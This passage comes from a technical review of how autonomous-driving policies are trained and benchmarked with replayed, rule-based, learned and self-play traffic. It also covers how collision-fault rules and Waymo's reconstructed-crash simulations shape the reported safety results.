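The policies were also weak drivers. Fu and colleagues kept the designs simple to show what the simulator could do, and expected later work to improve on them considerably. A policy that only imitated recorded drivers collided in 4.59% of scenes with IDM traffic, slightly less often than the best policy in the table. The recorded human paths produced collisions in about 0.6% of scenes, mostly because of noise in the data. A more capable policy might have learned to be careful in IDM traffic too.

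The collision rate counts any contact, whoever caused it. If a policy slows its car down and a replayed car hits it from behind, the scene counts as a collision. Some of the 25% may therefore come from replayed cars that could not brake, rather than from a policy that failed to account for other road users.

### What replayed traffic teaches

Replayed vehicles can hit a car that is not where the recorded driver was. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters when a reward contains only penalties for crashing and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts, a policy can get a perfect score by never moving, because other vehicles stop or drive round it. In replayed traffic, they run into a stationary car, so the policy has to keep moving. This may partly explain why the replay-trained policies in Waymax travelled further than the IDM-trained ones.

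In everyday driving this pressure can be useful. When Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy with a reward that matched nuPlan's scoring rules, standing still already scored well on speed, comfort and time to collision. Replay helped the policy avoid settling on that behavior, because each simulated car started at the recorded human speed and could be hit if it stopped. The same kind of reward worked worse in CARLA, where the policy got stuck standing still.

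In an emergency, the pressure to keep moving could be harmful. If a car brakes hard with a replayed vehicle close behind, that vehicle hits it at full speed, however early the braking starts. A policy that meets this often enough could learn to brake gently or swerve instead, even though most real followers would slow down. The planner that steered into a parked car in the earlier example made the same error, but this policy would learn it from experience.

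A policy also learns how to treat pedestrians from the fixed paths they follow in training. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a digital map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. Copies of the policy drove the moving cars, but the pedestrians crossed along precomputed paths.

The researchers then staged 64 encounters with a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. The policy stopped before the crossing in 14% of them, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%, and drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%. Sisask and colleagues count driving behind as yielding, which is reasonable if the pedestrian keeps walking. But in the Santa Monica example, the same swerve fails if the girl stops or turns back. The pedestrians in the staged encounters also kept to fixed paths, so neither the training nor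 the test could reveal that weakness.

### Training on both, or on replay alone

One remedy is to train in both kinds of traffic. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues gave each simulation an equal chance of using replayed or IDM traffic. They trained their policy, CaRL, by reinforcement learning on 500 million simulated steps. It earned reward mainly for completing its route, and a collision ended the simulation.

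Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, used replay alone, because their reward depends on it. At each step the policy earns more the closer it is to where the recorded human driver was, and the closer its speed is to that driver's. The position part of the reward is

exp(−δ / 3κ)

where δ is the distance from the recorded position and κ is how far the recorded driver moved in that step. An error equal to κ gives 0.72, and an error three times as large gives 0.37. If other cars reacted to the policy, the recorded driver's path might no longer be a sensible one to follow. A gap that the human used could have closed, for instance. Replay keeps the path valid as a guide, and the training run ends if the policy crashes, leaves the road or strays too far from the recording.

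The table compares these policies on the same 1,118 nuPlan scenes, each 15 seconds long. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress, speed and comfort. The figures for CaRL and the rule-based planner come from Jaeger and colleagues, and the others from Canevaro and colleagues.

| Planner | How it learned | Score in replayed traffic | Score in IDM traffic | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 0.7 |
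| CaRL | Trial and error, half replay and half IDM | 91.3 | 90.6 | 0.7 |
| DriveMLP | Trial and error, replay only | 90.4 | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Flow Planner | Imitation of recordings | 90.4 | 83.3 | 7.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation of recordings | 89.9 | 82.8 | 7.1 |
| PlanTF | Imitation of recordings | 84.3 | 77.0 | 7.3 |

CaRL trained in both kinds of traffic, and its score dropped the least among the learned planners when the traffic began to react. This does not prove that the mixed training was responsible, because CaRL and DriveMLP also differ in their rewards, networks and amount of training, and CaRL was tested with the same IDM cars used in half of its training. Part of each drop comes from the traffic rather than the planner, since even the recorded human path's score fell from 93.5 to 80.3 in IDM traffic.

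DriveMLP shows that a policy can learn from replay alone and still drive fairly well when others react. Simple imitation with the same network scored 54 in replayed traffic and 32 in IDM traffic. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that imitators learn correlations between other cars' positions and the recorded driver's actions, and that these correlations no longer hold when the cars move differently. For example, an imitator might learn to merge when the car behind slows, although that car slowed because the human was merging. A policy that drives during training must deal with the results of its own mistakes, which may make it rely more on its own motion and less on such correlations.

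In tests that support this idea, extra information about the ego vehicle's speed and steering helped DriveMLP but hurt the planners trained by imitation. In ordinary driving, then, training a policy on the effects of its own actions may matter more than whether the other cars react.

Similarity to a human driver is a poor guide in an emergency, though. If the recorded driver did nothing unusual, a swerve earns less reward than carrying on, and DriveMLP's reward does not distinguish the milder of two crashes. Canevaro and colleagues report late braking among other failures.

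### Practising against copies

Self-play offers a third kind of partner, cars that react as the policy itself would. Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether self-play training carries over to other traffic, using 1,000 Waymo scenes with merges, blocked lanes and other difficult encounters. Their planner trained with a simple reward for reaching its goal without crashing or leaving the road.

Each planner receives a score from 0 to 100. It gets zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, and otherwise earns points for comfort and good lane-keeping. The rule-based planner in the table is PDM-Closed, which predicts that other cars will keep a constant velocity.

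| Other cars in the test | Self-play planner | Rule-based planner | Hybrid of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner's policy | 59.5 | 29.2 | 74.0 |
| SMART, which imitates recorded drivers | 47.2 | 30.4 | 62.9 |
| Aggressive style | 46.5 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| IDM | 45.1 | 24.1 | 57.1 |
| Normal style | 42.6 | 14.0 | 47.0 |
| Mixture of three styles | 42.6 | 12.7 | 44.9 |
| Cautious style | 40.1 | 8.4 | 39.1 |
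| Replay | 37.1 | 20.7 | 52.4 |

The self-play planner did best among copies of itself and worst in replayed traffic. It scored about a third higher with copies than with IDM cars, but this alone does not prove that it had overfitted. The rule-based planner, which never trained against other cars, also scored higher with the self-play cars, by about a fifth, which suggests that they are easier for any planner to drive among. Cautious traffic lowered scores because cars that kept yielding blocked the way.

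The collision rates are stronger evidence. The self-play planner caused almost no collisions among copies of itself. Among IDM cars it caused about ten times as many, and the rate did not steadily improve over 100 billion training steps, equivalent to more than 300 years of driving. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap. At-fault collisions were most frequent against replayed cars, which never make room.

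The hybrid planner recovers some of the lost safety. It uses the rule-based planner whenever that finds an acceptable path. Otherwise it simulates each of the self-play policy's preferred actions for one second, assuming that other cars keep a constant velocity, and carries out the best. In replayed traffic it scored 52.4, compared with 37.1 for self-play alone. Assuming that other cars won't react guards against the self-play policy's tendency to expect too much cooperation. The experiment does not separate the effect of this check from that of the rule-based planner.

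Sisask and colleagues also concluded that their policies, which had trained with a variety of partners, relied too much on other vehicles' cooperation. They drew the reward weights at random for every car, so some drivers put avoiding crashes above almost everything else and others gave it little weight. In Waymax, among IDM cars, their better policy collided in 2.20% of scenes and the other in 4.32%. The researchers watched 56 failures, including cases of leaving the road. In 14% of them the policy hit a vehicle that had braked in front of it or come from the side, and in 11% it moved into another car's lane and that car hit it.

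Copies of a policy can also settle on conventions that people do not share. In 63 staged encounters at junctions and roundabouts, copies of the policy drove two cars on course to collide, one on a main road and one on a side road. There were no crashes, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases, and hiding the line where the side-road car should yield changed the outcome only once. A human on the main road would usually expect to go first. If the policy came from the side road and also expected to go first, the two drivers would lack the agreement that had kept the copies from colliding.

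In the training records, cars with a crash penalty below a tenth of the maximum were involved in 49% of collisions. About 19% of pairs would be expected to include such a car, so these pairs crashed roughly four times as often as the rest. The other driver's penalty made little difference, which suggests that a careful driver had limited ability to prevent a crash with a careless one.

Training with varied partners can work better on a larger scale. GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system that also varied the rewards, trained for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It collided in 0.43% of the Waymax scenes, about a fifth of the rate of Sisask and colleagues' better policy. GigaFlow's network was about ten times larger, and the two systems trained on different maps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of practising with varied drivers. Jaeger and colleagues add that GigaFlow's policy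 was given information in the Waymax test about which lane the human driver had used, which may have made the task easier.

### Evidence from the last second

These comparisons mostly come from scenes of 8 to 15 seconds, long enough for drivers to notice each other and adjust. Emergency policies have had much less testing of this kind.

*Addressing crash-imminent situations caused by human driven vehicle errors* (Dong, Chen and Labi, 2021) presents a controller for crashes that other drivers cause. It forecasts the ego vehicle's motion from its past movements and planned controls, but forecasts each other vehicle's motion only from that vehicle's past movements. It then uses model predictive control to choose the safest of many random sequences of steering and braking, measuring danger as the sum of 1/TTC (time to collision) over nearby vehicles.

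In CARLA, the controller avoided more than 85% of crashes even in the tightest situations. But it forecasts the same behaviour from the other driver for every manoeuvre it considers, so it cannot favour a manoeuvre because the other driver would help, or reject one because the other driver would react badly.

CaRL's tests in CARLA come closer to emergencies than its nuPlan tests do. The 36 CARLA routes each contain 5 to 21 dangerous situations of seven types, and CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, an earlier learned planner. In one of CaRL's two common failures, a car runs a red light at high speed and hits CaRL's car from behind. In an example from Jaeger and colleagues, CaRL tries to escape towards the opposite lane but accelerates too slowly, and the other car doesn't react. A human driving the other car might brake on seeing the danger, which would help, or might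 swerve unhelpfully towards the same lane.

None of these studies compared an emergency policy trained among road users who react with one trained among road users who do not. Even for models of ordinary traffic, researchers seldom compare training beside replayed cars with training all the cars together, as Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*.

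The Waymax result may not carry over to emergencies, because which type of traffic is better for training depends on the manoeuvre. In the earlier example of a car braking with a follower close behind, the harm of braking was 225 if the follower never reacted and about 28 if it braked after one second. With an IDM follower, which stops in time, the harm is zero.

If the alternative to braking is hitting a parked car, with a penalty of 100, a policy trained with IDM followers would learn to brake, while one trained on replay would learn to hit the car. Hitting the car is the worse choice if most followers respond within a second. The IDM-trained policy is more likely to make the dangerous choice when deciding whether to pull out in front of someone.

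Simulated people with realistic delays would avoid both errors, provided that some of them also fail to react or react badly. A fair test would combine Porav and Newman's range of emergencies with Waymax's method of swapping the traffic, and would include following drivers who brake late, oncoming drivers who steer back, and pedestrians who stop, run or turn round. The policy would also need to be trained with a mixture of these people, because one trained only with pedestrians who always stop could learn to rely on that, just as the IDM-trained policies relied on other drivers braking.

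## Errors from replayed traffic in benchmark results

The choice of traffic also affects how well a finished policy scores. Many benchmarks test the policy among replayed road users, who keep following their recorded paths even when the policy drives differently from the recorded human. The results therefore include some crashes that real drivers would have prevented and miss others that real reactions would have caused.

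### How replay adds crashes and hides them

Suppose a human drove the recording car at 15 m/s with another car following 15 metres behind at the same speed. If a policy drives the same stretch at 12 m/s, the replayed follower closes the gap in five seconds and hits the ego vehicle from behind. It then continues along its recorded path, even if that takes it through the ego vehicle. A real driver could have avoided the collision by easing off the accelerator.

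A similar error occurs at junctions. A driver on a side road may have waited for the recording car to pass and then pulled out. If the policy brings the ego vehicle to the junction two seconds later than the human did, the replayed car pulls out in front of it. The front of the ego vehicle hits the other car, so the crash looks like the policy's mistake.

A benchmark that replays recorded traffic does not detect a crash that would happen only if another road user reacted to the manoeuvre. In the earlier crossing example, the other car cleared the ego vehicle's path with less than a tenth of a second to spare. If its driver had braked, the car would still have been in the way. The replayed car always clears the path, so the benchmark records a near miss.

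A recording also contains only the road users that the recording car's sensors detected. If the policy turns where the human driver went straight, or falls well behind, it encounters fewer road users that it could hit. The simulator in *Apollo World* (2026) therefore generates extra vehicles that approach from side roads or come out from behind obstructions.

### The same scenes with and without reactions

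Li and colleagues ran the same scenes with replayed and reactive traffic in AETHER. They tested four planners that work from sensor data: UniAD, VAD, TransFuser and GaussianFusion. The first three used only camera images, and GaussianFusion also used lidar. In each kind of traffic, each planner drove 55 recorded scenes three times, once from the recorded starting position and speed and twice from a slightly shifted start. Runs lasted up to 12 seconds. Four replay runs failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs of runs to compare.

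In one run of each pair, the other vehicles replayed their recordings. In the other run, they followed their recorded paths but used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to brake for whatever blocked them. Pedestrians replayed their recordings in both runs. Li and colleagues counted a collision as the ego vehicle's fault unless that vehicle was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The table gives the number of runs with each kind of collision.

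| Planner | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 50 | 1 | 28 | 32 |
| UniAD | 52 | 0 | 26 | 29 |
| GaussianFusion | 58 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| VAD | 35 | 0 | 35 | 46 |
| All | 195 | 9 | 113 | 139 |

Under replay, 30% of runs included a collision that was not the ego vehicle's fault, compared with 1.4% when the other vehicles could brake. Of these collisions under replay, 98% were rear-end. The ego vehicle had braked at more than 4 m/s² in the previous two seconds in only 6% of cases, so hard braking explains few of them. In one UniAD run, the planner drove more slowly than the human had, and the replayed car behind hit it after 5.75 seconds. With reactive traffic, the same car braked and the run continued to the time limit.

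The true number of rear-end crashes probably lies between 9 and 195. AETHER's IDM followers respond instantly and can brake at up to 9 m/s², so they avoid some crashes that people would not. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) reports a pilot test in which the car ahead braked on a script and followers with default IDM settings never hit it because they kept such large gaps. The researchers then varied the followers from timid to aggressive and measured the smallest gap as well as the number of crashes. In AETHER the ego vehicle rarely braked hard, so attentive human followers would probably have avoided most of the 195 crashes too.

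*Apollo World* reports a similar effect. Reactive traffic raised the share of ordinary scenes that passed the collision check from 92.3% to 98.9%. It removed 87% of the replay collisions in those scenes and 94% in a separate set of dangerous scenes.

### Whether replay hides the ego vehicle's own mistakes

Li and colleagues' data only weakly support the claim in their abstract that replay under-counts the collisions that the ego vehicle causes. At-fault collisions rose from 113 under replay to 139 in reactive traffic, an increase of four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to +10 points, or from about 13 fewer collisions to 66 more. Li and colleagues describe the change as not significant in the body of the paper.

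At-fault collisions rose for all four planners, but these increases are not independent because the planners drove the same scenes. The interval for each planner's increase also includes zero.

Some of the rise may come from added vehicles rather than from reactions. In the reactive version, the simulator adds up to six vehicles wherever traffic around the ego vehicle thins out, so the planner has more vehicles it could hit. This would still be a flaw of replay, because replayed traffic lacks those vehicles.

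Rear-end hits may also have cut some replay runs short, leaving the planner less time to make its own mistakes. According to the paper's text, any vehicle collision ends a run, but its sample settings file stops a run only for at-fault collisions. If every rear-end hit ended a run, 24.5% of the remaining replay runs had an at-fault collision, compared with 21.5% of the corresponding reactive runs, which would reverse the apparent under-count. However, the two kinds of collision add up to between 42% and 50% of each planner's runs, whereas Li and colleagues report that 39% to 47% of runs had any collision. Some runs must therefore have had both kinds, which suggests that at least some continued after the first collision.

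At-fault collisions are also subject to error, because AETHER reconstructs what the cameras would have seen, and the images get worse as the ego vehicle strays from the recorded route. In reactive traffic, 36% of at-fault collisions happened when the simulator had flagged the view as unreliable, so the planner may have been responding to a faulty image in those cases.

The figures from *Apollo World* suggest that replay hides few crashes in ordinary driving. With replay, 7.7% of ordinary scenes failed the collision check. Removing 87% of those failures leaves about 1.0%, close to the 1.1% failure rate in reactive traffic, so the reactions caused almost no new collisions. Emergencies could differ, because in normal driving a planner seldom depends on another driver holding an exact course.

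Replay did not change the ranking of the four planners in AETHER, although planners next to each other in the ranking had scores too close to tell apart. One likely reason the ranking did not change is that the score ignores collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault.

### Counting only at-fault collisions

Benchmarks that replay recorded traffic usually deal with false crashes by penalising only at-fault collisions. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) justifies this on the grounds that the other vehicles in the benchmark do not react when a policy departs from the recording. NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan in replayed traffic. A collision counts as at-fault if the ego vehicle hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or is hit on its side while in a junction or in more than one lane.

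Filtering out not-at-fault collisions works well for ordinary driving. It would remove all 195 of AETHER's under replay, most of which were probably false. A similar filter in the nuPlan benchmark may explain why some planners score almost the same there in replayed and IDM traffic. *MDG* (2025) reports that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 90.1 with replay and 91.6 with IDM traffic on one set of scenes. A simpler planner that uses IDM to drive the ego vehicle scored 70.4 and 74.4. The planners trained by imitation in the previous section scored about seven points lower in IDM traffic, so the filter does not make the two kinds of traffic equivalent.

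The filter discards too much for a collision-mitigation policy, which exists partly to deal with crashes that other people cause, such as by running a red light or drifting over the centre line. Benchmarks also define fault in different ways. In ReactSim-Bench, Zhang and colleagues grade the traffic rather than the ego vehicle, so their rule works the other way round. Apart from the exceptions described earlier, they blame the other vehicle if that vehicle's front hits the ego vehicle. The table applies the three rules as written to four crashes in which the ego vehicle is still moving.

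| Crash | NAVSIM | AETHER | ReactSim-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster car hits the ego vehicle from behind after it brakes | Ego not at fault | Ego not at fault | Other at fault |
| A car runs a red light and hits the ego vehicle's side in a junction | Ego at fault | Ego at fault | Other at fault |
| A car drifts out of the next lane and its front corner hits the ego vehicle's side | Ego not at fault | Ego at fault | Other at fault |
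| An oncoming car crosses the centre line and hits the ego vehicle head-on | Ego at fault | Ego at fault | Other at fault |

None of these rules considers traffic lights or who had right of way. They sort crashes by where the vehicles touched and how they were moving, so a head-on crash caused by a drunk driver counts against the policy, while a rear-end crash caused by the policy's needless braking does not.

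The second omission makes braking look too safe. In the earlier example with a car 15 metres behind, the follower's response time decided whether it hit the ego vehicle and how hard, but the filter counts every outcome as collision-free. A policy that brakes hard for a plastic bag therefore gets the same collision score as one that recognises the bag and drives on. Cicchino found that cars with automatic braking were hit from behind more often, and the filter removes this type of crash.

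AETHER's exemption for stationary cars also affects the slower version of the crossing example, in which the ego vehicle stopped partway into the other car's path and a driver who never reacted hit it about 0.3 seconds later. Under AETHER, the crash would not be the ego vehicle's fault because it had stopped, even though it chose where to stop. If it had still been rolling, the same crash would count against it.

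The rest of the score also ignores most of what mitigation achieves. Li and colleagues use a version of the NAVSIM formula:

score = N · D · (5T + 2C + 5E) / 12

N is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user and 0.5 after hitting a fixed object. D is 0 if a corner of the car leaves the drivable area by more than 0.3 metres. T is 0 if the vehicles would touch within 0.9 seconds at constant velocity. C measures comfort, and E compares the car's progress with the recorded human's.

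An at-fault crash therefore scores zero at any speed, so the score has the same flaw as the flat penalty described earlier. A policy that drives onto the verge to avoid an oncoming car also scores zero, as if it had hit the car. Even a successful emergency stop scores only about 0.13 out of 1 (5 × 0.3 / 12) if time to collision (TTC) falls below 0.9 seconds, the braking breaks the comfort limits and the car covers 30% of the human driver's distance.

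A benchmark for emergencies could instead keep every collision, record its impact speed and run the scene again with following vehicles that take about a second to respond. Replay probably caused any crash that disappears in the second run, while a crash that remains should count against the policy. AETHER's paired runs come close to this, but its following vehicles respond without a human reaction delay.

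### Replacing IDM traffic with learned traffic

Reactive traffic can introduce its own errors. Peng and colleagues tested this by scoring eight planners on nuPlan scenes, first with IDM traffic and then with the learned, diffusion-based traffic of nuPlan-R. They also scored the recorded human drive, replayed exactly by the ego vehicle. The table gives the scores, from 0 to 100, on a set of difficult scenes chosen because PDM-Closed had scored lowest on them.

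| What drives the ego vehicle | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | Replay | 68.80 | 85.85 | +17.1 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learning | 76.07 | 67.44 | −8.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 67.33 | −7.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 68.83 | 75.70 | +6.9 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 62.26 | 57.49 | −4.8 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.34 | 73.41 | +13.1 |
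| RasterModel | Learned | 52.44 | 51.12 | −1.3 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 49.06 | 55.71 | +6.7 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 42.80 | 46.13 | +3.3 |

PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid beat the human by six or seven points in IDM traffic, but in learned traffic they trailed the human by about 18 points and fell behind two of the learned planners. On a random sample of scenes, both lost only about one point and stayed ahead of every learned planner, so the reversal appears only where interaction is difficult.

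The human's low score is due more to IDM than to the human's driving. The recorded path suited the traffic that day. IDM cars keep different gaps and hold the centre of their lane, so after a few seconds one of them may be in a place that was empty during the real drive. The ego vehicle, which is replaying the recording, then drives into it. A benchmark that gives the real drive 69 out of 100 can also penalize a policy for driving as a person would.

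However, a high score for the human drive does not prove that the traffic is realistic. Plain replay would give the human the highest score, because the human path fits the recorded traffic almost perfectly. Some of nuPlan-R's vehicles still replay the recording, which keeps the traffic close to the original and may favour planners trained to imitate recorded drivers. Four of the five learned planners gained points. Even so, the human drive failed outright in 8.5% of the difficult scenes, for example through a serious collision or by leaving the road.

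In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with cars controlled by SMART. They tested 14 planners and baselines on 1,090 ordinary scenes, 280 difficult ones and 30 lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. Nearly all scores were lower than with IDM traffic, so the IDM results had overstated the planners' performance. A planner can exploit IDM cars by pushing in from the next lane, because they don't react to it at first and then brake too hard.

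Both studies found that rule-based planners do worse in difficult, interactive scenes, but their results for learned planners differ. Learned planners mostly did better in nuPlan-R, while planners trained by imitation did worse in simple scenes with SMART traffic. One possible reason is that SMART moves the surrounding vehicles itself, so its traffic departs further from the recording that those planners learned from.

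Hagedorn and colleagues also found that many planners handled lane changes and turns better in SMART traffic, where other drivers responded to them. Planners that had driven in simulation during training were the best and most stable. Every planner struggled in the hardest lane changes, but the learned ones failed abruptly while the rule-based ones maintained reasonable basic behaviour. The evidence comes from only 30 scenes, too few for a reliable measurement, but it suggests that a good average score may not predict how a learned planner behaves in an emergency.

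To make runs repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues had each SMART car always choose its most probable next movement. This gives every planner the same typical drivers and leaves out unusual ones, such as a driver who freezes or turns back at the last moment. *Apollo World* reports that, in scenes with dense interaction, the ego vehicle's collision rate was 3.8% when the other vehicles made their most likely choice, 2.1% when they drove as cautiously as possible and 15.6% when they drove as aggressively as possible. A collision rate measured in reactive traffic therefore depends heavily on the kind of driver the designer chose.

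### Scores tied to the recorded drive

A benchmark can also penalise a policy directly for leaving the recorded path. For example, nuPlan's open-loop score compares a planner's proposed trajectory with what the human driver did. In tests by Karnchanachari and colleagues, a simple IDM planner scored 0.30 out of 1 on this measure. Its closed-loop scores, for which it drove the car, were 0.73 in replayed traffic and 0.76 when IDM also controlled the other vehicles.

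Some closed-loop scores also measure a policy's distance from the recorded human drive. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this. The test compares two runs in which every vehicle moves identically and only the reference recording differs. If the score changes, the metric depends on the recording. Replaying the human drive always gets full marks on such a metric because its distance from the recording is zero, so no policy can score higher, however well it drives.

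An example is an empty two-lane road where the recorded human drove in one lane and a policy drives in the other at exactly the same speed. Both drives are equally safe, smooth and legal, but a rule that measures distance from the human's position marks the policy as failing for the entire drive.

To measure the effect of scoring against a recording, Hajieghrary and colleagues ran their own planner through 150 Waymo scenes with IDM traffic and scored it on 25 rules. Two rules depended on the recording. One required the car to stay within 2.4 metres of the human's position at the same moment, and the other required it to stay within 4 metres with a limited difference in heading. The planner scored 10.1 points below the human replay on these two rules, but 0.04 points below it on the 16 safety and traffic rules that did not refer to the recording, with a confidence interval from −1.07 to +0.52.

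With all 25 rules, the planner lost to the human in 44 scenes and won in 32, with differences under half a point counted as ties. Excluding the two rules and the comfort rules left 16 safety and traffic rules, on which the planner lost in 30 scenes and won in 34.

The paper was assessing its own planner, and part of that planner's deficit was real. The planner left the drivable surface and broke speed limits somewhat more often than the human driver, and almost all of these lapses occurred in the half of the scenes where it strayed furthest from the recording. Distance from the human's driving can therefore be a sign of a mistake, but it is not enough to determine whether the planner made one.

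An emergency stop breaks both rules within about a second. Suppose the human driver carried on at 15 m/s in the recording, while the policy brakes at 8 m/s² for a child the benchmark's designers added to the scene. After t seconds of braking, the car is 4t² metres behind the human's recorded position. It breaks the 2.4-metre rule after 0.8 seconds and the 4-metre rule after one second, and by the time it stops it is 14 metres behind. It goes on breaking both rules until it catches up. If it starts braking five seconds into a 19-second scene and never catches up, it scores about 30 out of 100 on the stricter rule. A rule that checked whether the car was still on its route according to the map would not penalise the stop.

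## Unresponsive partners in reconstructed crashes

Some researchers deliberately assume that other road users do not react, because they expect this to make their results cautious. The clearest example is Waymo's study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where its robotaxis operate. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) uses counterfactual simulation, which re-runs a recorded or reconstructed event with one participant's behaviour replaced. In this study, Waymo's driving software replaced one of the drivers in each crash. The other party never reacted to the software, even if the real person had braked or swerved.

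The researchers began with all 107 fatal collisions recorded in the city between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed the speeds and paths without knowing who would use its work. The software could replace only the drivers of cars and other light vehicles without trailers, on mapped roads with limits of 45 mph or less, which left 72 crashes. In some, the software could take either driver's place, so there were 91 roles to simulate, 52 as the initiator and 39 as the responder.

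### Making the vehicles meet

Replacing a driver can make a crash disappear for an uninteresting reason. Suppose a human was driving at 65 mph on a 45 mph road, 100 metres from the point of impact. The software keeps to the limit, so it arrives 1.5 seconds later, when the other car may have gone. Scanlon and colleagues wanted to know what the software would do if the two did meet, so they aligned each simulation in six steps:

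1. They loaded the reconstructed crash into the simulator.
2. They found where the driver they were replacing had begun to brake or swerve.
3. They extended that car's earlier motion as if the other party were not there.
4. They calculated where the two paths would overlap if both parties carried on as they had before any evasive action.
5. They ran the software on the same road without the other party, and timed the run so that it would reach the overlap at the same moment.
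6. They started the software further back, beyond the range at which its sensors could detect the other party, then added that party and let the software respond.

If a driver had run a red light, the researchers gave the software an artificial green light during alignment, because it would otherwise have stopped. They restored the red light for the test. If they did not know when a light had turned amber, they tried the possible times at half-second intervals and kept the worst result. They also ran every case five times and kept the worst result, though the outcomes barely differed.

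Alignment also treats the other driver as non-reactive before the emergency begins. A driver may have turned left because they misjudged the gap to a speeding car. If the software had been approaching at the legal speed, the same driver might have waited or turned safely, but in the simulation they still turn at the moment that produces a crash. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some of these conflicts would not occur with their vehicle on the road, so this part of the method makes the test harder.

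### What the software avoided

In the initiator's role, the software avoided all 52 crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, defined in the study as braking harder than 0.5 g or turning faster than 8.3 degrees per second. It stopped at red lights, waited for gaps and stayed in its lane. These results hardly depend on the other party's behaviour, because no conflict arose for that party to react to.

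As the responder, the software avoided 32 of the 39 crashes (82%), reduced the severity of four (10%) and left three unchanged (8%). In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind. The car was waiting at a red light in one, pulling away on green in another and travelling at a steady speed in the third. A car in that position can do little, but the driver behind could have prevented the crash by braking in time.

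In all four of the milder crashes, another vehicle turned left across the software's path. The turning vehicle in the first crash was a motorcycle. The table gives the speed of the responding vehicle at impact and the highest risk of serious injury to anyone in the crash.

| Case | Impact speed, human driver | Impact speed, software | Injury risk, human driver | Injury risk, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
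| 1 | 43 mph | 35 mph | 48% | 37% |
| 2 | 51 mph | 29 mph | 29% | 12% |
| 3 | 39 mph | 13 mph | 11% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 42 mph | 24 mph | 29% | 13% |

The comparison may understate the improvement because the human figures come from real crashes, in which the turning driver may have braked, while the simulated one never did.

Of the 32 crashes that the software avoided as responder, 20 needed no urgent manoeuvre, for example because it detected the danger early and slowed down. Of the 12 that did, seven involved pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming cars, and five were at intersections. The assumption about the other party matters most in these 12 cases and the four milder crashes, where the software had little time or room.

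### Replaying first, then modelling a response

A year earlier, Waymo had used a different method. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, almost all of it with a trained operator in the driver's seat. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what its software would have done without the takeover. In the first run, the other road users repeated the movements they had made after the takeover.

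If another road user's recorded path overlapped with the simulated car's, Waymo ran the event again with a model of human collision avoidance in place of the replay. This removes false rear-end hits like those in replay-based benchmarks. Such a hit could occur if the software would have slowed for a pedestrian but the operator took over and sped up, so the recorded car behind never had to slow. The modelled driver brakes or swerves after a delay that depends on how much events differ from what the driver expected, and stays within the limits of human braking and steering. Waymo built separate versions for pedestrians, cyclists and heavy trucks, and fitted them to records of real collisions and near-collisions.

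More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest led to 29 simulated contacts, which brought the total to 47 when added to 18 actual ones. Sixteen were rear-end collisions, 15 were angled collisions, such as those between crossing or turning vehicles, and 10 were sideswipes. Three involved a pedestrian or cyclist touching the stationary car, two involved a reversing vehicle, and one was head-on. Waymo expected none of them to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

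The head-on collision involved the wrong-way driver described earlier. Waymo could have used its response model here but kept the driver on the recorded path because of signs of impairment or fatigue, whereas the 2021 study treated everyone as unresponsive.

The response model may have a weakness in rear-end crashes. Real vehicles ran into the back of the Waymo car 14 times, but simulated ones did so only once, when the software braked almost to a stop during a left turn and the car behind was too close and too fast. One explanation is that operators take over for dangers ahead and seldom for a driver approaching from behind. Another is that simulated followers respond more reliably than real ones. The model gives a single response to each situation, so it cannot also represent a driver looking at a phone. The published counts are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

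### Is the assumption conservative?

Scanlon and colleagues call an unresponsive partner "generally a conservative modeling technique" because drivers often do something to avoid an imminent crash. For a count of avoided crashes, the technique is conservative if reactions prevent at least as many crashes as they cause. In that case, the 82% is, if anything, an underestimate.

The study does not establish how other road users' reactions would have changed the result, but its figures set limits on the effect. If reactions had spoiled all 12 of the successful urgent manoeuvres and prevented none of the seven remaining crashes, the software would have avoided 20 of 39 crashes, or 51%. If reactions had spoiled none and prevented all seven, it would have avoided every crash. Both extremes are very unlikely. The true figure could be above or below the 82% found with unresponsive partners, and each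 crash that a reaction adds or removes moves it by 2.6 percentage points.

Reactions would probably help in the three rear-end crashes, because braking by a follower in the same lane always helps. Their effect in the four left-turn crashes is less clear, because a turning driver who brakes too late to stop short of the other lane will stop in it.

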